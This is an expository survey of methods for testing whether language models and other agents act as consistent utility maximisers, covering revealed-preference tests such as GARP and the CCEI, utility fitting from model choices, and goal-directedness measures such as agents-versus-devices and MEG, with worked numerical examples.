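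Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ (the cost of xₛ at prices pₜ − the cost of xₜ at prices pₜ).

For our agent, each cost difference is 8 − 10 = −2. The inequalities therefore require U₂ to be less than U₁ and U₁ to be less than U₂, which is impossible.

Afriat's theorem avoids the problem that every policy maximises some utility function, because it specifies in advance that utility depends only on the quantities of goods. The evaluator therefore can't explain the purchases by supposing that the agent enjoys paying high prices. She also can't suppose that it is indifferent between all bundles, because the theorem assumes that for any bundle, there is a slightly different possible bundle that the agent would like better.

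An agent either passes or fails GARP, so Afriat introduced the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) to measure the size of a failure. The evaluator picks a fraction e and counts a purchase as revealing a preference only if the rejected bundle would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the remaining preferences satisfy GARP. In the example, both strict preferences remain at any e above 0.8, since 8 is less than 10e. At 0.8, each rejected bundle costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8, which economists usually interpret as an agent wasting up to 20% of its money.

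Andrews points out a flaw in the index, which can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the agent again buys (2, 4) at the first prices, but buys 3⅓ units of each good at the second. This second bundle would have cost exactly 10 at the first prices, so the first purchase reveals a preference for (2, 4) over it. The second purchase reveals a strict preference the other way, so GARP fails. But if e is even slightly below 1, the first preference no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties almost never occur if the evaluator draws the prices at random, separately for each purchase, and the agent spends its whole income.

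The CCEI also depends on the design of the experiment, so a higher average in one experiment than in another is not good evidence that its participants were more rational. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) cites evidence that the index is highly sensitive to design, and analyses an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 purchases from three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. In an experiment described below, people who made 25 purchases from two goods averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

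### How often random choices would pass

Passing a test means little if almost any behaviour would pass. Economists check this by simulating agents that choose at random, and the share that fail measures the test's power.

The two purchases in the example make a weak test because an agent choosing at random would pass with probability 8/9. Suppose the agent picks a point uniformly at random on each budget line. It violates GARP only if each bundle would have been strictly cheaper at the other prices. One third of each budget line meets that condition, so the agent fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

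More purchases make the test harder to pass, because they create more chances for a contradiction. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that more goods can make it easier. For a fixed number of purchases, if prices keep varying enough across goods, the share of random choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

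They argue that any cycle of preferences must include a bundle that the agent could also have afforded when prices were higher, on average, than when it bought the bundle. That can happen only if the agent spent heavily on goods that were exceptions to the general rise. An agent that spends at random across many goods rarely favours any particular group of them that heavily, just as a thousand coin tosses rarely give 70% heads. With price variation like that in US grocery data, over 95% of random agents pass a test of 10 purchases once there are 11 goods. With 50 purchases, the share reaches 95% by 20 goods.

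Andrews expects GARP to be a more demanding standard for language models in settings richer than the two-good experiments researchers have run so far. Given Crawford and Tian's result, that richness should come from more purchases, which are easy to collect from a model because it can make thousands of them without fatigue. An evaluator can also restrict the utility function further. In one of Crawford and Tian's simulations, with 24 goods and 10 purchases, practically every random agent passed GARP. When the test also required the goods to form six separate groups, each with its own utility function, at most 7% passed.

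Choosing each new budget in response to the agent's last purchase can make the test weaker rather than stronger. Crawford and Tian simulated an established design in which the previous bundle is always exactly affordable at the new prices. With 10 goods and 20 purchases, 97% of random agents passed, compared with 77% when the budgets were independent. The design also produces the exact ties that can raise the CCEI to 1 even when GARP fails.

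### Language models with money to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first such experiment on a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices, and repeated the series 100 times in each of four settings. The goods were two risky assets in one setting, money today and money in a month in another, money for the model and money for a stranger in a third, and meat and tomatoes in the fourth.

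In every setting, the average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999, and between 81 and 95 of the 100 series had no GARP violations. Chen and colleagues also tested a sample of 347 Americans, divided between this format and the two variants described below, and the Americans scored lower. The test had high power, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

But the high scores depended on the format of the questions. The original prompt gave prices as the amount of a good that one point would buy. When Chen and colleagues gave them as the number of points one unit would cost, the average CCEI fell to about 0.9 for risk, time and food, and to 0.698 for dividing money with a stranger, even though the budgets were the same. When the model had to choose from a list of 11 bundles on the budget line, its averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also dropped, but by less.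 Chen and colleagues suspect that in an unfamiliar format the model falls back on patterns that are common in text, such as splitting things equally or picking the first or last item on a list.

Even the near-perfect scores may not have reflected preferences about the goods. An agent that always spends half its income on each good satisfies GARP perfectly, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. It can do this without knowing what the goods are. GPT-3.5 responded more to prices than such an agent would. But when Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to its purchases, the weight on the first good was between 0.501 and 0.512 in all four settings, and the curvature was also similar. For people, the weights ranged from 0.513 to 0.735. The model seems to have used one rule for dividing points between any two things, whether meat and tomatoes or itself and a stranger.

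Giving a model a persona can also change its score. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) compared plain GPT with versions given expert roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist. According to Andrews, the roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Andrews recommends keeping one role throughout each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that a model should have the same preferences when playing an economist as when playing a chemist. But if a model answers the same problem differently when the evaluator rewords it, Andrews counts this as a real violation. By that standard, a fair test of GPT-3.5 would have pooled its purchases from both ways of stating prices.

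### Testing the axioms one at a time

Other researchers have tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms directly. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a set of questions for each, which models had to answer with A, B or "Indifferent":

- For completeness, the model chose between two options, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and then saw them again in the opposite order. It passed if it picked the same option both times.
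- For transitivity, it made all three comparisons among three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death. It failed if its answers formed a cycle.
- For continuity, it chose between a certain $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. It passed if it switched only once.
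- For independence, it chose between two options, and then between gambles that mixed each with the same third option. It failed if its preference flipped.

In every model family tested, models that reasoned in writing before answering complied more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues told models to act out fear, anger, joy or sadness, or added a corresponding signal to their internal activations. This modestly reduced compliance, and making the emotion stronger reduced it further.

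Some of these questions don't measure the axioms they are named after. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, which show up when a small bonus fails to settle a choice, and none of the completeness questions adds a bonus. Swapping the order of the options detects a habit of picking whichever comes first, but an agent with gaps could pass by having a fixed way of breaking ties. The continuity questions have the problem that Andrews described. An agent that refuses any risk of getting only $10 violates continuity, but it would pass by taking the certain $20 at every step up to 95% and switching to the $30 once it was guaranteed. For continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues also told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so a failure may reflect a mistake in arithmetic or in following instructions, and is little evidence of what the model would otherwise prefer.

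*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" in yet another sense. Its completeness index is the probability that the model answers with one of the options offered, calculated from its next-token probabilities. A model could score 1 on this index even if it always chose the first option listed.

The questions also differ in how easily a model can pass them by chance. A model that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would pass half of the completeness questions. It would pass three quarters of the transitivity questions, because only two of the eight possible patterns of answers form a cycle, so a transitivity score of 75% is no better than chance. In the continuity test, which has 21 steps, it would switch exactly as required only about once in 105,000 attempts. An overall compliance rate that combines such different tests is hard to interpret.

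An earlier study accounted more carefully for chance. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with choice experiments designed for people, and compared statistical models to decide whether the answers violated transitivity. The answers mostly satisfied it, and the only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions.

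Inconsistent answers can, in theory, cost a model money. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, used language models' incoherent probabilities to construct bets that guaranteed the models a loss, and used their cyclic preferences to construct sequences of trades with the same result. Chadwick and colleagues also showed how to reduce these weaknesses by correcting the models' answers afterwards, which protects whoever relies on the answers but does not change the model itself.

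### Testing beliefs and preferences together

An agent could have coherent probabilities and satisfy GARP, yet fail to combine its beliefs with its preferences when it makes decisions. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test for this in 2015. The evaluator varies the prices of claims that each pay out in one possible state of the world, such as rain or dry weather, and the agent divides its income between them. The test checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single concave utility function for money could explain every purchase.

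Suppose the agent has an income of 10 and both claims cost 1. It buys 6 units for rain and 4 for dry weather. When the dry-weather claim costs 2, it buys 3 for rain and 3.5 for dry weather. These purchases satisfy GARP because the agent could not afford the first bundle at the second prices. But the first purchase implies that the agent thinks rain is more likely, since at equal prices it has no other reason to want more money if it rains. It should still want more money if it rains when the dry-weather claim costs twice as much, but it buys less for rain than for dry weather. No pair of beliefs and preferences of the required kind fits both purchases.

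Echenique and Saito's general condition rules out contradictions of this sort among any number of purchases. It pairs larger payoffs with smaller ones so that each state and each purchase appears equally often on both sides, which cancels out the agent's beliefs and its overall budget. The comparison then depends only on prices, and an agent with diminishing returns to money can't consistently have bought the larger payoffs where prices were higher. Andrews turns this into a score between 0 and 1 by leaving out pairs of payoffs that are too close together, much as the CCEI leaves out bundles that are too close in cost.

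An agent can fail the test for a reason that some people would defend. If it needs more money in dry weather, say to water its crops, its two purchases may make sense. Echenique and Saito have a weaker version of the test that allows for this. The standard version also excludes ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones.

Tak and colleagues offered models $30 for drawing a red ball and let them choose between an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. Most of the models almost always chose the urn with the known mixture. This may be ambiguity aversion, but a model would also choose this way if it believed that the unknown urn held mostly black balls. To rule this out, the evaluator would also have to offer a prize for drawing black. Andrews found no study that had applied Echenique and Saito's test, or a similar one, to a language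 model.

### Many goals fit the same record

Suppose an agent with an income of 10 buys (4, 3) at prices of 1 and 2, and (3, 4) at prices of 2 and 1. Each bundle would have cost 11 at the other prices, so neither purchase reveals a preference between them, and the agent passes GARP with a CCEI of 1. Afriat's inequalities can be satisfied whether the first bundle's utility is equal to, slightly higher than, or slightly lower than the second's. The evaluator therefore knows that some utility function fits the choices, but can't tell which bundle the agent prefers, if either.

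Passing a consistency test also does not show that the agent's goal is good. Andrews therefore suggests penalizing a model for inconsistency during training only alongside other training signals that distinguish good goals from bad ones.

To find out which goal a model has, an evaluator must either observe many more choices or assume a form for the model's utility function. Andrews recommends checking for consistency first, because an estimate of a utility function is only meaningful if the model's choices come close to fitting one.

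## Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices

An exact test such as GARP treats every contradiction as a failure, but language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. To estimate a goal from such answers, researchers fit a utility function that allows for some randomness, then check how well it predicts choices they left out of the fit.

### From pairs of outcomes to utilities

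Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 one-line outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question asked a model which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, it would prefer, and told it to reply only with the letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they tested only some of the pairs, concentrating on those whose utilities looked close and on outcomes they had rarely compared.

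They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It assumes that each time the language model considers an outcome x, the utility of x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

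where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose there are three outcomes, a horse, a kayak and $10, and each has a variance of 0.5, so that the square root in the formula is 1. The model picks the horse over the kayak in 14 of 20 answers, and the kayak over the $10 in 14 of another 20. Φ(0.524) is about 0.7, so the mean utilities in each pair must differ by 0.524. If the $10 has a mean of 0, the kayak has 0.524 and the horse 1.048. Φ(1.048) is about 0.85, so the fit predicts that the model will choose the horse over the $10 about 85% of the time, although the evaluator has not yet asked about that pair. If she asks and the model picks the horse most of the time, the prediction was correct. If it picks the $10 most of the time, the three preferences form a cycle, and no set of means can get all three pairs right.

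Held-out accuracy is the share of option pairs not used in fitting for which the fitted utility function predicts the model's more frequent choice. It doesn't measure the strength of preferences, so an option chosen 55% of the time counts the same as one chosen 99% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues measured a model's scale by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As scale increased, held-out accuracy rose and the rate of cycles among three outcomes fell, to below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of completeness. But decisiveness is poor evidence about completeness here, because a question that allows only "A" or "B" can't reveal a preferential gap.

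### Lotteries and open-ended questions

A utility function that correctly ranks outcomes known for sure may still fail to predict choices between lotteries. To predict them, it must have the expected utility property, meaning that a lottery's utility equals the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. To test for this property, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the lottery's expected utility. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and nothing has −1, the lottery should have a fitted utility of 0. The fitting method doesn't guarantee this result, because it estimates the distances between utilities from how consistently the model chooses and doesn't use the lottery's probabilities.

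The average error shrank as MMLU scores rose. It also shrank for lotteries with unstated odds, where the correlation was −0.68. One such lottery is a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, whose utility should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model considers each. Mazeika and colleagues did not set a level of error that would count as failing, so the result shows a trend towards expected utility but doesn't establish that any model maximises it.

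Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models value some states as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, two starting states each led to two final states with different probabilities. For larger models, the utilities of the final states, weighted by their probabilities, explained a starting state's fitted utility fairly well. They explained it poorly when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, which suggests that the good fit was not an artifact of the method.

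Mazeika and colleagues tested utility maximisation with open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. They checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. With many paintings to choose from, 60% is far above chance, but the fitted utilities still mispredict up to two in five of the largest models' answers.

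### Forced choices, wording and option order

Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to compare how much models value different people's lives. They calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) attributes results like this to the forced choice. When GPT-4o had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again ranked some countries above others. When it could answer "neutral", it consistently valued lives equally. The tenfold exchange rate therefore depends on the question as well as on the model. GPT-4o may still not be impartial, since it may have learned in training to profess equality. An evaluator could learn more by varying the number of lives. If GPT-4o stayed neutral between ten lives in one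 country and eleven in another, that would suggest a preferential gap rather than indifference.

Another objection is that models often favour one answer letter regardless of which option it labels. Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model picks the same letter every time to express indifference when it has no other way. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50% preference, and for a wide range of models this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices on held-out pairs.

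That is a good reply to the objection that order effects make the choices meaningless, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, because a preferential gap could produce the same pattern. If the model also answered "A" in both orders at $3,500, a gap would be the more natural explanation.

Superficial changes to the questions matter less. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the request, and placed the questions after long passages about software problems. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes.

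Cues about the purpose of a choice have larger effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. The treat effect may be reasonable, since people buying a treat often want something better. The gift card effect is harder to defend, because a dollar buys the same goods either way. If an evaluator pooled answers from both versions of a prompt, the fitted utility function would not describe the model's choices under either version.

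### Reading utilities from token scores

An evaluator with access to a model's internals doesn't have to ask the same question repeatedly. Before producing each token, a language model calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster treat the scores of the tokens "A" and "B" as the utilities of the two options. If these scores are u(A) and u(B), then

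P(A) / P(B) = exp( (u(A) − u(B)) / τ ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 1.1 makes the model choose A about three times as often as B. Economists use the same formula for a person who adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the highest total. The noise has a slightly different distribution from Thurstone's, but the idea is the same.

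This equivalence holds for any model, even one that always prefers the letter A, so it is not evidence of rationality. That evidence has to come from how the scores change with the content of the options.

Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models had to answer immediately with one token. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven open models directly, and relied mainly on repeated answers for five closed ones. To cancel any bias towards a letter, they showed each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps. They then fitted the utility function

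V = r − β(r² + s²),

where r is the expected return in per cent, s is the standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk.

All 12 models were risk averse, but β varied from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen's β gives them utilities of 4.6 and 8.8, so Qwen should favour the riskier portfolio. Ministral's β gives them utilities of 3.6 and 0.1, so Ministral should favour the safer one. To check the method, Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to have a β of 0.0045, then estimated it as 0.00456 using portfolios the model had not seen in training.

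Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both, and preference cycles were rare. Irrelevant features of the menu were a bigger problem. When portfolios A and B were identical, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 put almost all the probability on one letter. This is harmless when the portfolios are the same, but the same bias could also determine the choice when they are nearly equal.

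Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also changed the odds between those two. Buchanan and Foster score this on an index where 1 means no change. Gemma 4 averaged 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.920, a factor of about 1.2. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

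The index itself accounts for part of the difference between models. Gemma 4's scores respond almost forty times as strongly as Llama's to the same difference in utility, so a disturbance of the same relative size changes its odds far more. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama models that differed only in the target scale of their scores, and quadrupling that scale lowered the index from 0.948 to 0.496. Comparisons of how well different models ignore irrelevant options should correct for this scale.

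All of these results concern answers a model gives without reasoning first. A model that reasons before answering may choose differently, and its utilities would then be harder to infer from the scores of a single token.

### Preferred outcomes as prizes

If a fitted utility function describes something a model is trying to achieve, the model should do better work when good work leads to an outcome it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

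They began by repeating the Thurstonian fitting in four domains. The outcomes in the first three were saving people of various religions, animals of various species, and people from various countries. The fourth consisted of political proposals. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944, and the lowest figure among the 28 combinations of model and domain was 0.889. Some of these predictions were easy, because the first three domains varied the number of lives at stake, and the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. But accuracy averaged 0.921 for the political proposals, which had no such number.

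The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models saw the task and the two entries, but not the promised outcomes, and judged which entry was better or declared a tie. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and domain, and 8,400 in all.

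Leaving out ties, entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. To check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice, Zhou and Ackerman ran three more comparisons with the same tasks:

| What differed between the two prompts | Entry whose wins they counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
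|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome as the prize | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for maximum effort, or no request | Request for effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" as a description of the model | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome as the prize, or no stated prize | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The request for effort worked reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The win rate was 61.8% for translation and over 80% for each of the other tasks. Word counts, which don't depend on the judges, show the same contrast between the request and the preferred prize. The request lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and failure reports by 66, while the preferred prize lengthened them by 0.3 and 1.6.

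These comparisons show that the models could write better entries and that the judges could recognize them. The models were also not already doing their best for every prize, since entries written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against standard-prompt entries, which entries written with a request for effort had easily beaten. Larger differences in fitted utility did not reliably raise the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The confidence interval rules out an average win rate much above 54%. Even that figure would overstate the effect on a typical entry, since more than half of the comparisons were ties.

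The prompts' instruction to focus solely on the task might have hidden an effect, because the models could have taken it to mean they should ignore the prize. But harmful prizes lowered the quality of the work under the same general set-up, so the models did not ignore the prize entirely.

The experiment leaves open whether the models believed the promise. Let q be the probability a model assigns to the sponsor paying, Δp the amount by which extra effort raises its chance of winning, ΔU the utility it would gain from the outcome, and c the cost of the effort. An expected-utility maximiser makes the effort only if

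q × Δp × ΔU > c.

If q is close to zero, even a strong preference will not change the model's work. A model could reasonably doubt that a good essay will save 1,000 people from terminal illness, and Zhou and Ackerman did not measure whether the models doubted it. The results with harmful prizes don't show whether the models believed the offers, because a model may have learned in training to respond poorly to harmful requests whether or not it believes them. A follow-up could ask the models how likely the sponsor is to deliver the prize, or use smaller prizes that arrive during the conversation, so that a model could see earlier promises kept.

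A trained assistant might also give every user the same standard of work whatever the prize, but its preferences could still affect which actions it chooses. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found preferences reflected in models' advice about donations and in the requests they refused, but found mixed or no effects on task performance. The null result is therefore good evidence that fitted utilities don't predict how well these models write for a promised prize, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it could bring about a preferred outcome directly. Zhou and Ackerman also note that cost kept them from testing the latest frontier models.

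### Estimating utility from accepted and declined contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured beliefs and decisions together. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them on average, so accepting every contract had an expected profit of zero. They ran 512 of these nine-contract sequences.

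To estimate a model's utility function u, they grouped its decisions by w, its profit so far. Within each group, they looked for the probability p that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. At that threshold, a rational agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts contracts only when it estimates at least a 70% chance of success. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the equation becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar therefore lowers the model's utility more than twice as much as gaining one raises it. An agent that maximized average profit would have a threshold of 50%. Repeating the calculation at other levels of profit gives the rest of the utility function.

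The thresholds accounted for nearly all of the decisions. Every model was risk averse and overestimated its chance of success, even after repeated failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely lowered its estimates and made roughly zero profit. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their own probabilities and did badly because those probabilities were too high, which an evaluator could not have determined from the profits alone.

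The evidence for rational choice is weaker than it looks, however. Barkan and colleagues count it in the models' favour that every fitted utility function rises with profit. But rearranging their equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1)).

For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, if one extra dollar raises utility, the next one does too, so the fitted function had to increase regardless of what the models chose.

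The test of whether a model follows a threshold was lenient, though a model could still have failed it. Barkan and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the same decisions they scored it on. The models also stated their probability and their decision in the same short reply, so the decision may have followed from the number they had just written. And the instructions told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could raise the threshold above 50% without any aversion to risk. A stricter test would drop that instruction, ask for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, and check the fitted thresholds on new contracts.

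## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A fitted utility function is useful if it predicts choices that the evaluator left out of the fit. Some researchers go further and define having a goal in terms of predictive success. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do.

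*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. If we suppose that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are more useful. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the neural network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

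### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a comparison of two hypotheses. A device reacts to its inputs by some fixed rule, with occasional errors. An agent takes the best action for some goal, also with occasional errors. Each hypothesis averages over many possible rules or goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

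The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis is that the triangle chooses its next move from its last move and the type of square in front of it, and the agent hypothesis is that it is trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the surprise for each hypothesis, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path under that hypothesis, so lower is better.

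| Path of the triangle | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Indirect route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of about 6.85 gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent because no simple reflex would have got it there. The path that changed direction counts as an agent's only if agents may switch goals. Otherwise, the agent hypothesis has a surprise of 92.1 and is the worse explanation.

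The method gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, but this means only that the device hypothesis predicted the path better than the other hypothesis did. An observer who gave each of the four possible moves an equal chance would predict it better than either hypothesis, with a surprise of 100 × ln 4, or about 139. The result also depends on which goals the observer has listed. A triangle that went straight to an empty corner would match none of the four goals, so the method might classify it as a device.

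An observer could instead ask only whether a system is consistent with being a rational agent, as Biehl and Virgo propose in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). They check whether its internal states can be read as beliefs that it updates correctly and acts on optimally. Consistency is a weak requirement if the observer looks only at outward behaviour and can choose any goal and beliefs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove that every system can then be read as a rational agent in at least one way, though that reading may be trivial. For example, any behaviour is optimal for a system that believes its actions don't affect whether it succeeds.

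### From a goal to a prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

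The evaluator begins with a causal model, which records what depends on what. For example, a mouse's move depends on where the cheese is, and whether it gets the cheese depends on both its move and the cheese's location. The evaluator then proposes a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

A perfect maximiser of this function would always get the cheese, so a single wrong move would show that the mouse is not a perfect maximiser. To allow for imperfect agents, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility the mouse could attain, from −1 to 1. For each level, they find the most random policy that attains it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its level of success. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding on the right and succeeding 60% of the time on the left. The most random policy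 with the same overall success rate succeeds 80% of the time on each side.

For a single decision, these policies all have the form

P(move | what the mouse sees) ∝ exp(β × the expected utility of the move),

where β measures how reliably the mouse acts on the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random. As β grows, it almost always takes the best move, and if β is negative it favours the worst one. In this example, the probability of going towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

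The evaluator picks the β that best predicts the real mouse's moves, which is ln 2, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Under that policy, the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

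These numbers measure the evidence for the cheese hypothesis over guessing. After about 24 moves, the 80% mouse's record will typically be 100 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under guessing. The perfect mouse's record exceeds that ratio after seven moves.

For a policy π that makes several decisions, the general definition is

MEG(π) = the maximum over β of the expected sum, over all decisions, of [ln π_β(the action taken) − ln(1 / the number of available actions)],

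where π_β is the most random policy for that β. The evaluator computes π_β backwards from the last decision, so that the value of each move includes what an equally unreliable agent could expect to gain afterwards. She then adjusts β until π_β earns the same expected utility as the real policy.

MEG counts only the part of a prediction that comes from the goal. The lopsided mouse, which always succeeds on the right but is weaker on the left, also scores 0.19, although an observer who noticed this difference could predict its behaviour better than the goal alone allows.

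### What MEG guarantees and what it found

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same when the evaluator adds a constant to every utility or multiplies every utility by the same non-zero number. It therefore avoids the problem with scoring the delivery robot as a percentage of the best policy's average. The result depends on fitting β. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the perfect mouse's score from 0.57 to 0.67, even though the mouse's behaviour would be the same.

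They also prove that a policy that acts completely at random scores zero, and that a uniquely optimal policy gets the maximum score, which is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. Ten choices between four moves allow a score of up to 13.9, compared with 0.69 for the mouse's single choice, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable. Their third result is that an agent always scores zero for a goal that its actions cannot affect.

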